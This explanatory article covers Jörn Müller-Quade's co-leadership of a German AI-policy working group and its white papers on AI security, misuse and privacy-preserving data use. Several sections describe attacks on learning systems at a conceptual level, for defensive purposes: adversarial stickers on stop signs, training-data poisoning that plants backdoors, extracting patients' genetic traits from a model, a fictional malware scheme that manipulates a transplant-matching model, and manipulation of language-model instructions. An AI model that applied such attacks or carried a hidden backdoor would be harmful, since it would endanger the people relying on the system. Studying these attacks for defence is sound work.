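# Jörn Müller-Quade as co-head of the IT security, privacy, law and ethics working group of Germany's Plattform Lernende Systeme

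## What is the Plattform Lernende Systeme, and what was Müller-Quade's role in it?

Jörn Müller-Quade is a German cryptographer and a professor at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT). By January 2018 he was co-heading the working group on IT security, privacy, law and ethics of the Plattform Lernende Systeme, a network of about 200 experts on artificial intelligence (AI) that Germany's research ministry founded in 2017. The experts work mostly at universities, research institutes and companies. Their seven working groups discuss what AI can do and what could go wrong with it, and publish recommendations. Müller-Quade's group, Working Group 3, has written about attacks on AI systems, criminal uses of AI, data protection and the certification of AI products.

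### A network that advises

Germany's research minister, Johanna Wanka, announced Plattform Lernende Systeme, a network for AI, in May 2017. Germany already had a similar network for connected manufacturing, Plattform Industrie 4.0. The ministry's main aim was to bring research and industry together, according to the platform's launch notice, *Innovation boost through artificial intelligence*. The platform's progress report, *Designing Artificial Intelligence for the benefit of society* (2020), attributes the suggestion to create it to acatech, the German national academy of science and engineering, and to an expert forum on autonomous systems that advised the government. The working groups started in October 2017.

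"Learning systems" is the platform's own term. Its statement of aims, *Selbstverständnis und Ziele der Plattform*, applies the term to machines, robots and software that learn from data how to do a task without being programmed for each step. In its newer publications, the platform mostly writes "AI" instead.

A steering committee sets the platform's direction. Its co-chairs are the research minister, currently Dorothee Bär, and the president of acatech, currently Claudia Eckert. Eckert took over on 1 July 2025 and has belonged to Working Group 3 since 2017, according to the platform's announcement of the change (Plattform Lernende Systeme, 2025). The ministry appoints every member of the committee, according to the latest progress report, *KI verantwortlich gestalten* (Plattform Lernende Systeme, 2025). The working groups, whose members serve without pay, sit below the committee, as does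 a managing office at acatech with staff in Munich and Berlin. The office coordinates the groups' work, publishes the results and prepares them for politicians, specialists and the press.

In its statement of aims, the platform promises scenarios, recommendations, design options and roadmaps, none of which is binding. It cannot make rules or approve products, and ministries can ignore its recommendations.

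The platform also calls itself an "independent broker", though a cabinet minister co-chairs it and her ministry picks the people who decide its strategy. The members of the working groups have their main jobs elsewhere and put their own names to what they write, so it is easier to believe that a single paper is independent than that the platform's overall direction is. The platform's ties to government also make it easier for its advice to reach at least one ministry, but they don't show that anyone there acted on it.

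### Müller-Quade and Working Group 3

Müller-Quade holds the chair of cryptography and security at KIT and is a director at the FZI, a computer science research centre in Karlsruhe. Cryptographers design methods that keep data secret or protect it from tampering, and try to prove that the methods work. In a statement for the platform's 2020 report, Müller-Quade described the procedure as defining exactly what the system has to protect, stating the assumptions openly, and then proving that any successful attacker must have broken one of them. He wanted AI security to come as close to this as possible. KIT also names him on a page about its security research, *Trustworthy Critical Systems for the Connected World*.

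Working Group 3 has two halves, one for IT security and privacy and one for law and ethics. The security half started from four questions:

- How can AI protect IT systems?
- What new threats arise when attackers use AI?
- What can happen when someone attacks an AI system, and how can its operators protect it?
- How can developers use personal data more flexibly without weakening people's right to "informational self-determination", the German legal term for control over what others learn about them?

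The group's first white paper, *Künstliche Intelligenz und IT-Sicherheit* (Müller-Quade and colleagues, 2019), has three main chapters, one for each of the first three questions. Answering the fourth requires lawyers as well as engineers, because a hospital that wants to train a model on patient records is not an attacker but has a legitimate aim that conflicts with patients' rights.

The law and ethics half asked who is liable when a learning system causes harm, how developers can prevent discrimination, whether the law should create a right to own data, and how the public can have a say when such systems are introduced. By 2024, the security half had also taken up generative AI, both as a tool for cybersecurity and as a source of risk for companies, and the law and ethics half had added AI in the courts and in democratic processes.

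The two subgroups also differ in membership. The platform's 2025 report lists fourteen members of the security subgroup besides its two heads. Seven come from universities and research institutes, and five come from companies, including IBM, the security firm secunet and the banknote and security-technology company Giesecke+Devrient. The other two are Werner Schindler of the Federal Office for Information Security, Germany's national cybersecurity agency, and Marit Hansen of the data protection authority of the state of Schleswig-Holstein. The law and ethics subgroup has twenty members besides its heads, and only three of them work for companies (Deutsche Telekom, IBM and SAP). In 2020 it also had a member from the German Trade Union Confederation, but the 2025 report lists no one from a trade union or consumer association in either subgroup.

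This mix affects how to read the papers. A security agency and a data protection authority bring knowledge of incidents and complaints, and companies know what they can build at a tolerable price. But some of those companies sell the protection that the papers discuss. Detlef Houdeau, who co-headed the group with Müller-Quade for several years, was responsible for business development at the chipmaker Infineon's digital security division, and an Infineon executive sat on the steering committee in both 2017 and 2025. These interests are a reason to check who signed a recommendation, though they don't make it wrong.

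### Who headed the group, and when

Müller-Quade is first recorded as head at a meeting in Berlin on 8 January 2018, where the heads of all seven groups presented their topics. The platform's notice of the meeting, *Designing AI*, gives the day but not the year. The year can be inferred because Wanka was still minister and a research centre at TU Dortmund reported on the new heads on 5 February 2018, in SFB 876's *Katharina Morik among the leaders of Germany's "Platform Learning Systems"* (2018). The groups had begun work in October 2017, so Müller-Quade may have become head some months before the meeting.

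Müller-Quade's first co-head was the legal scholar Eric Hilgendorf. They divided the subject between them, and in the videos in Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Media Center*, Müller-Quade introduces IT security and Hilgendorf introduces law and ethics. By 2020 Jessica Heesen, a media ethicist at the University of Tübingen, had replaced Hilgendorf. Frauke Rostalski, who teaches criminal law and legal philosophy in Cologne, later joined Heesen, and the two still headed law and ethics in September 2025, according to Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Law and Ethics*.

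Christoph Bieber of the Center for Advanced Internet Studies (CAIS) and Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, a legal scholar at TU Dresden, succeeded them on 1 January 2026. CAIS announced the change in *Christoph Bieber Takes Over as Co-leader* (2025), and by January the platform had listed both names on its *Law and Ethics* page.

Müller-Quade stayed on as co-head on the security side while his colleagues there changed. Houdeau was an ordinary member in 2020 and a co-head by the time of the platform's *PLS Fortschrittsbericht 2022* (2022). Houdeau still held the post in the 2025 report. Peter Rost of secunet, a member since at least 2020, then replaced him, and in February 2026 the platform's *IT Security* page listed Müller-Quade and Rost as heads. By then Müller-Quade had served for eight years. Long terms are common on the platform. Of the thirteen group heads it presented in January 2018, six were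 still in office in 2025.

The meaning of "co-head" changed over those years. In 2018 and 2020 the group had two heads, one for IT security and privacy and one for law and ethics. By 2025 each half had two heads, and Müller-Quade co-headed only the security and privacy half. A Working Group 3 text, such as one on AI in elections, may therefore come from the law and ethics half.

It is unclear whether Müller-Quade has remained co-head of the subgroup since February 2026. In June 2026, Plattform Lernende Systeme's page on the group, *WG 3*, listed thirteen members for security and privacy, including Rost but not Müller-Quade. His absence is weak evidence that he had left, because the platform describes the list as an excerpt and the page names no heads for either half of the group. The list also omits Bieber and Lauber-Rönsberg, who had taken charge of law and ethics five months earlier, though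 it still includes Heesen and Rostalski.

### How a paper comes about, and whose view it states

The group's work on certification, in which an independent body confirms that a product or process meets set standards, shows how the group usually developed a topic. In March 2020 Working Group 3 and the platform's data science group held a round table with people from research, industry and associations. Several projects already developing standards or tests for AI gave presentations, including one under the Federal Office for Information Security and a Fraunhofer institute. In April a short paper by Heesen and colleagues, *Zertifizierung von KI-Systemen*, set out the problem and left solutions to later texts. The two groups published a full white paper in November. That month the platform also announced the next topic, criticality, meaning how much harm an AI system could do in its particular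 use, and hence whether it needs regulating at all.

The law and ethics subgroup meets about four times a year, according to CAIS, so much of the writing has to happen between meetings. One of the heads may direct a text, as Heesen did with the group's 2020 ethics guideline, according to Plattform Lernende Systeme. White papers are still a current format, and in May 2026 the Cyberagentur, a federal agency for cybersecurity research, announced a new one on secure AI for business in its *PLS White Paper* (2026).

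The short discussion papers (*Impulspapiere*) state whose opinion they express. According to a note on its first page, the certification paper by Heesen and colleagues reflects "the opinion of individual authors" (translated), not that of a working group or the platform as a whole. The platform describes its work more loosely in the 2020 progress report, which states that "the working group presented" the same paper. The note is the better guide because it records what the signatories agreed to.

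The white papers are longer and have no disclaimer as blunt in their opening pages, but they also present their authors' views. Müller-Quade and colleagues called their 2019 text a discussion paper and described its proposals as first approaches to be developed further. The group's white paper on data protection also attributes its analysis to authors from Working Group 3. A recommendation in such a paper is neither government policy nor a resolution of the 200 members, and Müller-Quade's role as head of the group does not by itself make it his personal view.

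His own views are easiest to identify in press releases and progress reports, where the platform quotes him by name, separately from his co-authors. When the white paper on AI in medicine came out, a release on the science news service idw quoted him describing data as the weak point of medical assistance systems. For the data protection paper, the platform quoted him asking legislators for room to act instead of prohibitions.

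The table lists his documented role in the group's texts on security, data and certification. The data protection paper is not in the platform's list of publications up to November 2020 or its list for 2024 and 2025, so it dates from the years between.

| Date | Text | Müller-Quade's documented part |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | *Artificial Intelligence and IT Security*, white paper | Lead author on the cover |
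| April 2020 | *Secure and Safe AI Systems in Medicine*, white paper with the health group | Spoke for it as head of the group |
| November 2020 | *Certification of AI Systems*, white paper with the data science group | Co-head of Working Group 3 |
| Between 2020 and 2024 | White paper on data protection and the use of data for AI | Spoke for it as co-head |
| By 2022 | Scenarios on the misuse of AI systems | Statement on misuse as co-head |
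| July 2024 | *Edge AI*, white paper with the data science group on AI that runs on or near the user's device | Co-head for security and privacy |

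## What did the group say about attacks on AI, attacks using AI, and misuse?

Working Group 3 published its first white paper in April 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT was released. The paper dealt mostly with AI that classifies data, such as network traffic as normal or suspicious, or camera images by type of road sign. Müller-Quade and seven co-authors, four of them from companies and one from the Federal Office for Information Security, began with how such systems could help defenders.

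### AI for defenders

Many companies run an intrusion detection system, software that watches a network and raises an alarm when someone seems to be breaking in. Older systems compare network activity with "signatures", the traces that known attacks leave. They recognise known attacks quickly but miss any that aren't on their list, which someone has to update by hand. Anomaly detection instead starts from a model of normal operation and reports departures from it, such as when requests for a web page pass a certain number. Machine learning helps because the software can learn from the network itself what normal traffic looks like.

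Müller-Quade and colleagues wrote that this method can separate normal activity from abnormal, but not good from bad. An employee who downloads a large archive on a Sunday may look abnormal but be harmless, while an intruder who imitates ordinary users may look normal. In 2019, only human analysts or rules they had written could separate good from bad.

The authors therefore wanted AI to do routine work for specialists. The Federal Office for Information Security alone sent about 16 million warning emails in 2018, and software that ranks such warnings would give staff more time for the serious ones. But they thought that using cheap AI to avoid hiring specialists would not work for a company in the long run. They also saw a danger in leaving the final decision to a human who finds the situation too complex and trusts the machine blindly.

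They advised large companies to buy intrusion detection with AI functions and run it themselves, and said smaller ones could buy it as a service. Peter Rost, one of the authors, worked for Rohde & Schwarz Cybersecurity at the time.

### Why attackers start with an advantage

The authors described three asymmetries between attackers and defenders in IT security. The technical one is that an attacker needs only one weak point in a single line of code, while defenders have to fix all the weaknesses they know about and prepare for those they don't, many of which are in components that someone else supplied.

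The regulatory asymmetry arises because defenders in Germany must obey data protection law, European security rules and any future AI legislation, while attackers, who often operate from another country, ignore all of it.

Attackers can also buy security products on the open market, set them up in a laboratory and adjust their malware until it gets through. Defenders find it harder to get attackers' tools, and buying malware on the darknet may be illegal. Attackers often have more money than the small firms and institutions they target.

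The authors left open whether AI would make these asymmetries worse. Their chapter on dual use, meaning that the same method can serve both sides, gives some reasons to think it would. Software can collect personal details online and use them to tailor fraudulent emails to each victim. A learning system can improve "fuzzing", in which a tester feeds a program masses of random inputs to find the ones that break it. Attackers can also train a model on the traffic that an anomaly detection system accepts as legitimate, and then disguise their own traffic to match.

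In the acatech press release *The race in IT security*, Müller-Quade, as head of the working group, described "a new race between attackers and defenders in IT security". He urged companies and authorities to build up skills and invest quickly.

### Were attackers still behind?

In the white paper, Müller-Quade and colleagues judged that attackers were still behind legitimate developers as far as widespread use of AI for cyberattacks was concerned. They argued that such attacks required computing power, large training datasets, expertise and money, so systems built specially for crime were probably still limited to states and well-funded criminal organisations. But they saw two weaknesses in this argument. Attackers could often use tools that others had built for innocent purposes, and researchers were publishing new algorithms together with the code.

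The reasoning about cost holds only as long as attackers have to build their own AI. Anyone who can get hold of a finished model doesn't need to gather training data or develop algorithms. In a later paper on misuse, *KI-Systeme schützen, Missbrauch verhindern* (2022), Beyerer and Müller-Quade cited security researchers who had shown that the newest language models could write more convincing phishing emails than people could.

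That fits the forecast that AI would make attacks more efficient and easier to carry out on a large scale, which the 2019 authors took from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues. The result about emails suggests that the white paper's reassurance depended on capable AI being hard to obtain, though it does not show that attackers had overtaken defenders in general.

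### Three ways to attack a learning system

Many learning algorithms, especially neural networks, were not designed for settings where someone tries to deceive them. The white paper sorts these attacks by the stage at which they interfere.

An attack on predictions changes the system's input, not the system itself. A trained model has blind spots, where a small change to the input produces a wrong answer that a human observer can hardly understand. In the paper's example, from work by Eykholt and colleagues, stickers on a stop sign kept a vehicle's learning system from recognising it.

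Attackers can also interfere earlier, during training. A training set may contain millions of examples, which are hard to verify in full, so an attacker can slip in manipulated ones. The resulting model may be less accurate in general, or it may have a backdoor, a mistake planted by the attacker that appears only under particular conditions. The authors mention a neural network that steers a car the wrong way in special situations. Such a backdoor is hard to find by ordinary testing because the car drives normally the rest of the time.

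In attacks on private data, an attacker tries to extract information from the model through well-chosen queries. The attacker can sometimes recover details of the training data and link them to individuals, or reconstruct the model itself. The paper's example is a system that calculates doses of medication. Fredrikson and colleagues studied such a system for warfarin, a blood thinner whose proper dose depends partly on a patient's genes, and found that an attacker could infer patients' genetic traits.

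### Remedies, and the hope of a proof

For all three kinds of attack, Müller-Quade and colleagues recommended ordinary precautions such as encryption, and more research. They wanted researchers to harden models against manipulated inputs, at first aiming only to make them as hard to fool as people. They also wanted tests that generate strange inputs automatically, because testing only the usual cases misses the ones an attacker will choose. They called for learning methods that protect personal data, and for models that can explain their decisions.

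A further proposal is that AI systems should have a technical fallback for when they malfunction, come under attack or behave dangerously, so that the rest of the system keeps running safely. This is useful even if nobody finds a way to secure the model itself.

The other proposal draws on cryptography, Müller-Quade's field. It was that provable security, the cryptographers' method of exact definitions and stated assumptions, "could" (translated) also apply to AI. The proposal was a single sentence, with no explanation of how to carry it out. The stop sign shows why that is difficult. A proof needs an exact definition to start from. Cryptographers can define exactly what counts as breaking a cipher, but nobody has an exact definition of all the images that a person would recognise as a stop sign.

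Cryptography can help with the narrower problem of keeping data secret, by letting a computer work on data that remain encrypted. But Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, a member of the group, explained in Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Security in the AI age* (2023) that purely cryptographic solutions did not yet scale to models with billions of parameters. Even if they did, they would not stop the car from misreading the sign.

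### Misuse, with or without hacking

Müller-Quade led the March 2022 paper on misuse with Jürgen Beyerer, the director of a Fraunhofer institute for optronics and image analysis. Beyerer headed the platform's group on AI in hostile environments such as the deep sea. Eight other members and two guests wrote the paper with them. Detlef Houdeau was the only one of these ten who had also been on the 2019 team.

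Beyerer and Müller-Quade define misuse as using an AI system against its purpose in a way that violates fundamental values such as physical and mental integrity, democratic freedoms, privacy, property or the environment. In the official English summary, *Protecting AI systems, preventing misuse*, they call it "misappropriation with negative consequences". Using a system against its purpose can be harmless. For example, a program that spots unusual movements in video could help a football coach notice that a player has a slight injury. It would be misuse if a government used such technology to watch a minority.

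The definition leaves out a system that a government orders to watch a minority. Such a system is doing what it was built for, so it does not meet the first condition, even though the harm is the same or worse. The 2019 paper had at least mentioned AI that criminals develop specifically for their own ends.

acatech's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the press release on the paper, quotes Müller-Quade as head of the working group. He explained that someone may use an AI system as it is for a malicious purpose, without breaking into it. For instance, a system that recognises toxins for safety reasons could help someone develop new and more dangerous ones. He wanted developers to build in precautions that detect and prevent such uses, or at least make them much harder.

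Misuse is harder to defend against when nobody hacks the AI, because there is no intrusion for a detection system to find. In three of the paper's seven fictional scenarios, the AI is misused without being hacked. Militants attach explosives to underwater drones in a harbour, criminals have a language model write emails in the style of a chief executive, and a company uses its own production robots to monitor its workers.

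The last case explains why Beyerer and Müller-Quade's list of perpetrators unusually includes the organisation that operates the AI, alongside state bodies, terrorists, criminals and business competitors. The operator may want to control its staff or influence customers' behaviour, and firewalls don't protect against the system's owner. For the factory, the paper proposed anonymising data at the source, federated learning, and an agreement between management and the works council.

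### What to protect, and how

The authors wanted operators to decide what needs protection before choosing safeguards. They distinguished the AI system itself, including its hardware, software and data, from its mission and from its surroundings, which include people and other machines. They said operators should give the best protection to whatever would cause the most damage if misused, while also considering how likely an attack is.

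Several of the technical measures restrict what the AI can do or learn:

- Fixed rules can forbid certain actions. The system's own learning must not be able to change them, and at least two people should approve any change.
- A person can confirm what the system has newly learned before it takes effect, or the operator can slow the learning down between maintenance checks, which limits the influence of harmful examples.
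- Geofencing can switch off functions in certain places. Since an attacker may fake the location signal, the system should also compare it with what its other sensors detect.

The remaining technical measures are anomaly detection, reliable identification of authorised users and control over who may add training data. The paper also recommended organisational measures: clear rules for access, staff training, attention to security from the design stage onwards, and independent testing and certification. It acknowledged that such measures are often complicated and expensive.

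A scenario set at a World Cup final shows how a fixed rule can help. Hackers plant malware that changes the reference value for altitude, and a swarm of surveillance drones drops 200 metres towards the crowd. A separate set of rules forbids the drones to come within five metres of a person and forces them to brake, which prevents injuries. These rules are certified, ideally made by another manufacturer, and isolated from the rest of the software, so the hackers could not reach them. They are an example of the technical fallback of 2019, a simpler system that still works when the main one has failed completely.

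### The manipulated kidney transplant

The paper's medical scenario is more detailed and takes place after 2030, when laboratories sequence genetic material from the immune cells of donors and recipients. An AI model uses the results to predict whether a patient's immune system will form antibodies against a donor kidney. Transplant centres consider the prediction when choosing a recipient.

A patient with chronic kidney failure pays a hacker to move him up the waiting list. The hacker plants malware in the laboratory's information system. The malware alters the patient's laboratory values, requests a prediction from the model, and repeats this until the model calculates a compatibility of 95 percent or more with an available organ. The model works as its developers intended throughout, but on false data.

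In the bad scenario, the patient moves ahead of people who may need a kidney more urgently. The transplant centre relies on the model alone, contrary to normal practice, and operates. Complications begin a few days later, and the patient needs high doses of drugs that suppress his immune system. These leave him open to infections, so doctors repeatedly have to stop the drugs, and each time his body attacks the kidney. He loses it and returns to dialysis.

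In the good version, the manipulation comes to light before the operation. Beyerer and Müller-Quade combined several safeguards, each of which catches something different:

| Safeguard | What it catches or prevents |
|---|---|
| Intrusion detection system | The hacker's malware in the laboratory's network |
| Database that keeps a permanent record of every change | Altered values that do not fit working hours or an actual laboratory order |
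| Log of all requests to the model | A cluster of requests at night, from one source, with genetic data that barely differ |
| Detailed explanation of the prediction | The genetic traits behind the result, and how common that combination is |
| Independent monitoring of waiting lists | An unusual jump in the patient's position |
| Conventional compatibility test | A strong immune reaction that contradicts the prediction |
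| Rule that medical staff make the decision | An operation on the strength of the model's result alone |

The request log is the most specific evidence of this attack, because the malware has to query the model many times to find values that work. But a run of similar requests at night could come from a legitimate research project, so someone has to investigate, in line with the 2019 warning about anomalies in general. In the scenario, a phone call with the patient's kidney specialist also helps. Staff notice that the patient has spent very little time on the list, and the specialist tells them that his kidneys are still working fairly well.

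The conventional test is the strongest safeguard for the patient himself because it does not rely on the model's prediction. But the same laboratory carries it out, and if the result passes through the same infected system, the malware could change that too, a weakness the authors did not discuss. The independence that protected the football crowd would help here as well. The authors also wrote the happy ending, so the scenario is more useful as a guide to where safeguards belong than as evidence of how often they would work.

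### Generative AI in companies

The platform's white paper of April 2026 deals with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Müller-Quade did not co-write it, so it cannot be taken as his view of these newer systems. He made his statements in the press releases on the two earlier papers as head of the working group, before ChatGPT was released.

A team from three of the platform's working groups, led by Houdeau and Matthias Peissner, wrote *Generative KI verantwortungsvoll einsetzen*. Houdeau, who had left Infineon by then, represented the security subgroup, and Peissner, of a Fraunhofer institute for work organisation, the group on the future of work. Konrad Rieck was the only other co-author of the 2019 paper to take part. Daniel Gille of the Cyberagentur contributed as a guest.

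The biggest change from the earlier papers is that much of the danger now comes from people who mean no harm. Employees use public AI tools without the IT department's knowledge, often on their own devices, and type in personal data or business secrets. The information then goes to an outside provider, and the company cannot get it back. Employees may also mistake fabricated answers for facts. Houdeau and Peissner recommended approved tools, restrictions on access, training and clear responsibility for checking results. They also saw an opportunity in small language models, which a company can run on its own computers to keep sensitive data in-house.

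Attackers can still manipulate the instructions that a model receives, or get it to release confidential data. The authors considered generative AI already useful for simulating attacks on a company's systems, which helps to find weak points before attackers do. It can also help to sort security alerts. They were more cautious about using it to find suspicious patterns in network records that older methods miss, and expected this to require considerable research. Commercial products had used conventional machine learning for a version of this task since before 2019, so generative AI is not necessarily better at it.

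The recommendations still reflect the earlier hope for demonstrable security. Companies should adopt new methods for verifying the behaviour of models as soon as these become available. In the meantime, they should keep their software up to date and use multi-factor login. The authors left the comparison with AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks largely by themselves, to other platform publications.

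## How did the group propose to use personal data for AI while protecting privacy?

Working Group 3 first worked through the problem for a single patient. *Sichere KI-Systeme für die Medizin*, which Müller-Quade and seven co-authors published in April 2020, follows the data of Anton Merk, a fictional 65-year-old whose doctors use AI to help treat his lung cancer in 2024.

### The data of a cancer patient

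Merk's family doctor opens his electronic patient record, and an AI assistant suggests that he see a lung specialist. The specialist adds CT scans, which a second assistant analyses. In hospital, a third helps the surgeons plan and perform the operation, and a fourth works out which combination of chemotherapy drugs to use. Afterwards Merk lets researchers use his anonymised data. His health insurer provides the record but cannot read it, and drug companies get only aggregated data.

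An attacker could intercept and change data on their way into or out of the record. Others, including insiders, might tamper with the training data to make the assistant recommend the most expensive drug or confirm a research group's results. A hospital can distort the model just by withholding some of its cases. Thieves could copy files from a doctor's unencrypted disk or steal an access card kept with its PIN. If the data released for research are poorly anonymised, someone may be able to identify the patient.

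The group wanted hospitals to document how they choose training data and to let only identified staff upload it. Comparing the number of new entries with known disease statistics would show when a source had stopped delivering data. To open a record, a doctor would need a professional ID card with its PIN and the patient's health card. Anomaly detection would flag unusual requests, such as an orthopaedic practice fetching liver values. A neutral body commissioned by the state would look after the training data but not be allowed to add to or change it.

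The group proposed letting people bypass these barriers in an emergency. A doctor who needs to know about a drug intolerance, for example, should get access at once, like someone breaking the glass of a fire alarm. The proposal therefore gave priority to detecting improper access and identifying the culprit.

In *Patientendaten schützen, Diagnosen verbessern* (2020), Plattform Lernende Systeme's press release on the paper, Müller-Quade called data the "Achilles heel" (translated) of medical assistance systems. He argued that society benefits from medical AI only if there are enough usable data, but that the same data make the systems hard to secure. He also wanted the patient record to include allergies, diets and physiotherapy, with limits on how much each profession could see and for how long. A fuller record would help the AI but also make a single break-in more damaging.

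A model can't learn to recognise a rare disease from one hospital's few cases, so the group wanted hospitals to pool their data. It wrote that data protection rules prohibited this at the time, and looked for ways to get the same benefit without sharing patients' records. One was to send the model from hospital to hospital and train it at each. But the group thought nobody understood well enough what such a model might reveal about the patients whose data it had learned from. It considered it most promising to keep the model inside a sealed area of a chip or server at each hospital, and to encrypt it when it moved between them.

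### An assistant that holds no data

In *Secure and safe travel with AI* (June 2021), Hesse, Müller-Quade and members of the platform's mobility group described an app that learns a traveller's preferences and plans journeys across several means of transport. The app itself should hold no data. It should connect organisations that already have the data and take part voluntarily, such as transport companies and weather services.

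This avoids one large store for attackers to target, but the data still have to travel between the participants. Müller-Quade warned in Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Intelligent travel planning* that personal data are "a gateway for misuse", especially if someone can link poorly anonymised data back to the traveller. He also acknowledged that the app's suggestions improve as people share more about themselves.

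### The complaint about data protection law

In October 2023, Müller-Quade, Houdeau and seven co-authors argued in *Datenschatz für KI nutzen, Datenschutz mit KI wahren* that uncertainty about the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was keeping companies from using AI that would benefit society. The GDPR applies to all data about an identifiable person. They cited a 2021 Bitkom Research survey in which 13 percent of German companies used AI and half named data protection requirements as a major obstacle.

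They saw uncertainty about three principles in particular:

- **Consent.** People must know what they are agreeing to, but it is unclear how detailed the explanation and the choices have to be.
- **Purpose limitation.** A company that collects data for one purpose can't freely use them for another, yet developers often discover a new use only after training a model.
- **Data minimisation.** Companies may process only the personal data they need. Many AI users don't know in advance which data will turn out to be useful, so they collect everything and choose later.

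One of the paper's fictional cases involves a start-up whose device monitors and improves sleep. A university wants the patients' data to study the early detection of vascular disease. The start-up puts both purposes on one form, and patients must accept both or neither. Many refuse and can't use the device. The consent given by the others turns out to be too broad, so the project has to delete its data and stop.

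Müller-Quade and Houdeau concluded that the problem was inconsistent interpretation of the law rather than the law itself. Because fines could reach 20 million euros or four percent of worldwide turnover, many companies preferred to do without AI.

The survey only partly supports this. A company that names data protection as an obstacle may understand the rules and find them too strict. In another of the paper's cases, a drug company uses the sleep patients' data without asking them again because it judges that preventing heart attacks outweighs their interests. The GDPR allows such weighing for ordinary personal data, but Article 9 requires a further exception for health data. A company's legitimate interest isn't one of the exceptions it lists, so clearer guidance would not remove that obstacle.

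### Methods that protect the data

The group wanted technology to provide some of the privacy protection that the law now leaves to consent forms. It assessed a range of methods, many of them from privacy-preserving machine learning, which limits what anyone can learn about individuals when a model is trained or run. The table shows the group's assessments as of 2023.

| Method | How it protects people | Main drawback |
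|---|---|---|
| Anonymisation | Removes or blurs identifying details | Makes the data less useful, and no technical standard defines when it is complete |
| Synthetic data | Replaces real records with artificial ones that have similar statistics | Takes effort, and may not represent the originals well |
| Differential privacy | Adds random noise so that no single record stands out | Reduces accuracy, especially with small datasets |
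| Homomorphic encryption | Lets a computer work on data that stay encrypted | Needs too much computation to train deep neural networks |
| Secure multiparty computation | Lets several parties calculate a joint result without revealing their inputs | Requires a lot of communication |
| Confidential computing | Processes data in a sealed area of a chip | Users have to trust the manufacturer |
| Federated learning | Trains the model where the data are and shares only the results | Attackers can target the results |

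Marian Gläser, a co-author of the paper, came from Brighter AI, a company that sells anonymisation software. The paper's methods include a technique the company markets, which replaces a face in a picture with an artificial one but keeps the direction of the gaze. However, the paper describes the technique's legal status as uncertain.

They also considered data trustees, intermediaries that manage access to data on behalf of the people the data come from. In the version they found most interesting, the data stay with the trustee, and researchers or companies with permission work on them in a supervised computing environment. The trustee could be a public body or a business. In a related model, people use an app to decide which purposes they will allow their data to be used for, with the option of being paid. They warned that trustees could become very powerful, so the rules should require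 trustees from the start to act for the people whose data they manage. They also wanted public money to help trustees get started.

Explainable AI shows why a model reached a result, for example by using a simpler model to approximate the complicated one. Müller-Quade and Houdeau acknowledged that this doesn't hide anyone's data. They thought it might make people more willing to share data, and that the law could require explanations in return for freer use of data. But an explanation can leave out important information. If a travel assistant avoids a region because of a power cut, and its explanation system has no category for power cuts, the traveller won't learn the reason.

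### How federated learning works, and how it leaks

The authors thought federated learning and its relatives were the easiest of all these methods to use on a large scale. In federated learning, a central server sends a model to participants such as hospitals. Each hospital trains the model on its own patients' data and returns only the parameters, the numbers that determine the model's output. The server combines these parameters into a new model and sends it out for the next round.

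As an illustration, take a model with a single parameter and three hospitals with 100, 300 and 600 patients. After training, they obtain values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. The server gives each hospital a weight according to its number of patients:

(100 × 0.2 + 300 × 0.4 + 600 × 0.5) / 1,000 = (20 + 120 + 300) / 1,000 = 0.44

A simple average would be about 0.37, and each patient at the smallest hospital would count six times as much as one at the largest.

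The patient records have not left the hospitals, but the parameters still depend on them. In a simple example, the parameter is the share of patients with a certain mutation, and the smallest hospital has 20 such patients out of 100. When it admits one more patient, the share rises to 21/101, or 0.208, if that patient has the mutation, and falls to 20/101, or 0.198, if not. Anyone who knows who was admitted and sees the share before and after can tell whether that person has the mutation. Real models have far more parameters and a less direct link to each patient, but Müller-Quade and his co-authors had already warned in 2020 that comparing a model before and after training could expose patients.

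Combining the results makes it hard to tell from 0.44 what any one hospital contributed, but the server still receives each contribution separately. Secure multiparty computation can prevent this. Each pair of hospitals could agree on a secret random number, which one adds to its contribution and the other subtracts from its own. Instead of 20, 120 and 300, the server might receive 27, 118 and 295, which reveal little individually but still add up to 440. A sealed area of a chip could also do the adding, so that the server's operator never sees the separate values.

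Neither measure limits what someone could learn about patients from the finished model. For that, the hospitals can use differential privacy, adding enough noise to hide the effect of any one patient. A new patient's mutation makes a difference of about 0.01 at the smallest hospital but less than 0.002 at the largest. The small hospital therefore needs more noise, which is why the method works badly with little data.

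Müller-Quade and Houdeau wrote that federated learning with differential privacy had so far proved the best combination, and that running it in sealed hardware would close a remaining gap. However, this protection reduces accuracy. In their example, noise in the data could lead the sleep device to mistake a top athlete for an older woman with an irregular heartbeat and stimulate the athlete's body in a harmful way. A hospital, or someone who has hacked it, can also send manipulated parameters, and hiding the individual contributions makes the manipulation harder to spot.

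### Freer use for the common good

The group wanted the law to reward privacy protection. It proposed an exception in the GDPR for using data in the common interest under strict security and access controls, with more specific laws for each field. The group also proposed that the law should presume data to be anonymous if a company had used a certified anonymisation method, and that people should be able to delegate their data rights to a trustee.

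acatech's *Data protection with AI* (2023), the press release on the paper, names two conditions for this freer use. The purpose must serve the common good, and there must be no alternative to personal data. In the same release, Müller-Quade's call for room to act instead of prohibitions came with a specific request: legislators should explicitly permit technical methods of data protection.

The second condition is fairly strict, since developers would have to use statistics or machine data wherever these were good enough. The first is much looser, covering any activity that is not motivated only by individual aims and is "at least also" (translated) an expression of social responsibility. The authors give the example of a car rental company that wants to use data on customers' journeys to manage its fleet, which would increase its earnings and also cut carbon emissions. Many companies could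 make a similar case. The authors recognised this risk and called for clear criteria that also take later harm into account, such as a digital company using freely released data to build a monopoly. They did not work out those criteria, although the proposal depends on them.

### Where authorities and the law stand

Marit Hansen of the Schleswig-Holstein data protection authority co-wrote the paper, as did the legal scholar Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, who became Germany's federal data protection commissioner in 2024.

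The authorities have been more cautious about relying on technology. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, rejected the view that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant, and authorities have to judge this case by case. Methods such as differential privacy support a developer's claim of anonymity but don't prove it. To address such uncertainty, the white paper proposed certification, which would spare companies from proving the point each time, but this would work only if the certifiers could measure leaks reliably.

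For health data, newer laws allow some of what the authors wanted. Germany's Health Data Use Act, in force since March 2024, lets hospitals and medical practices use their existing patient data for research, quality assurance and statistics without asking for consent, though they generally may not pass the data on. The act also allows applicants to train and test medical AI on insurance data held by a federal research data centre.

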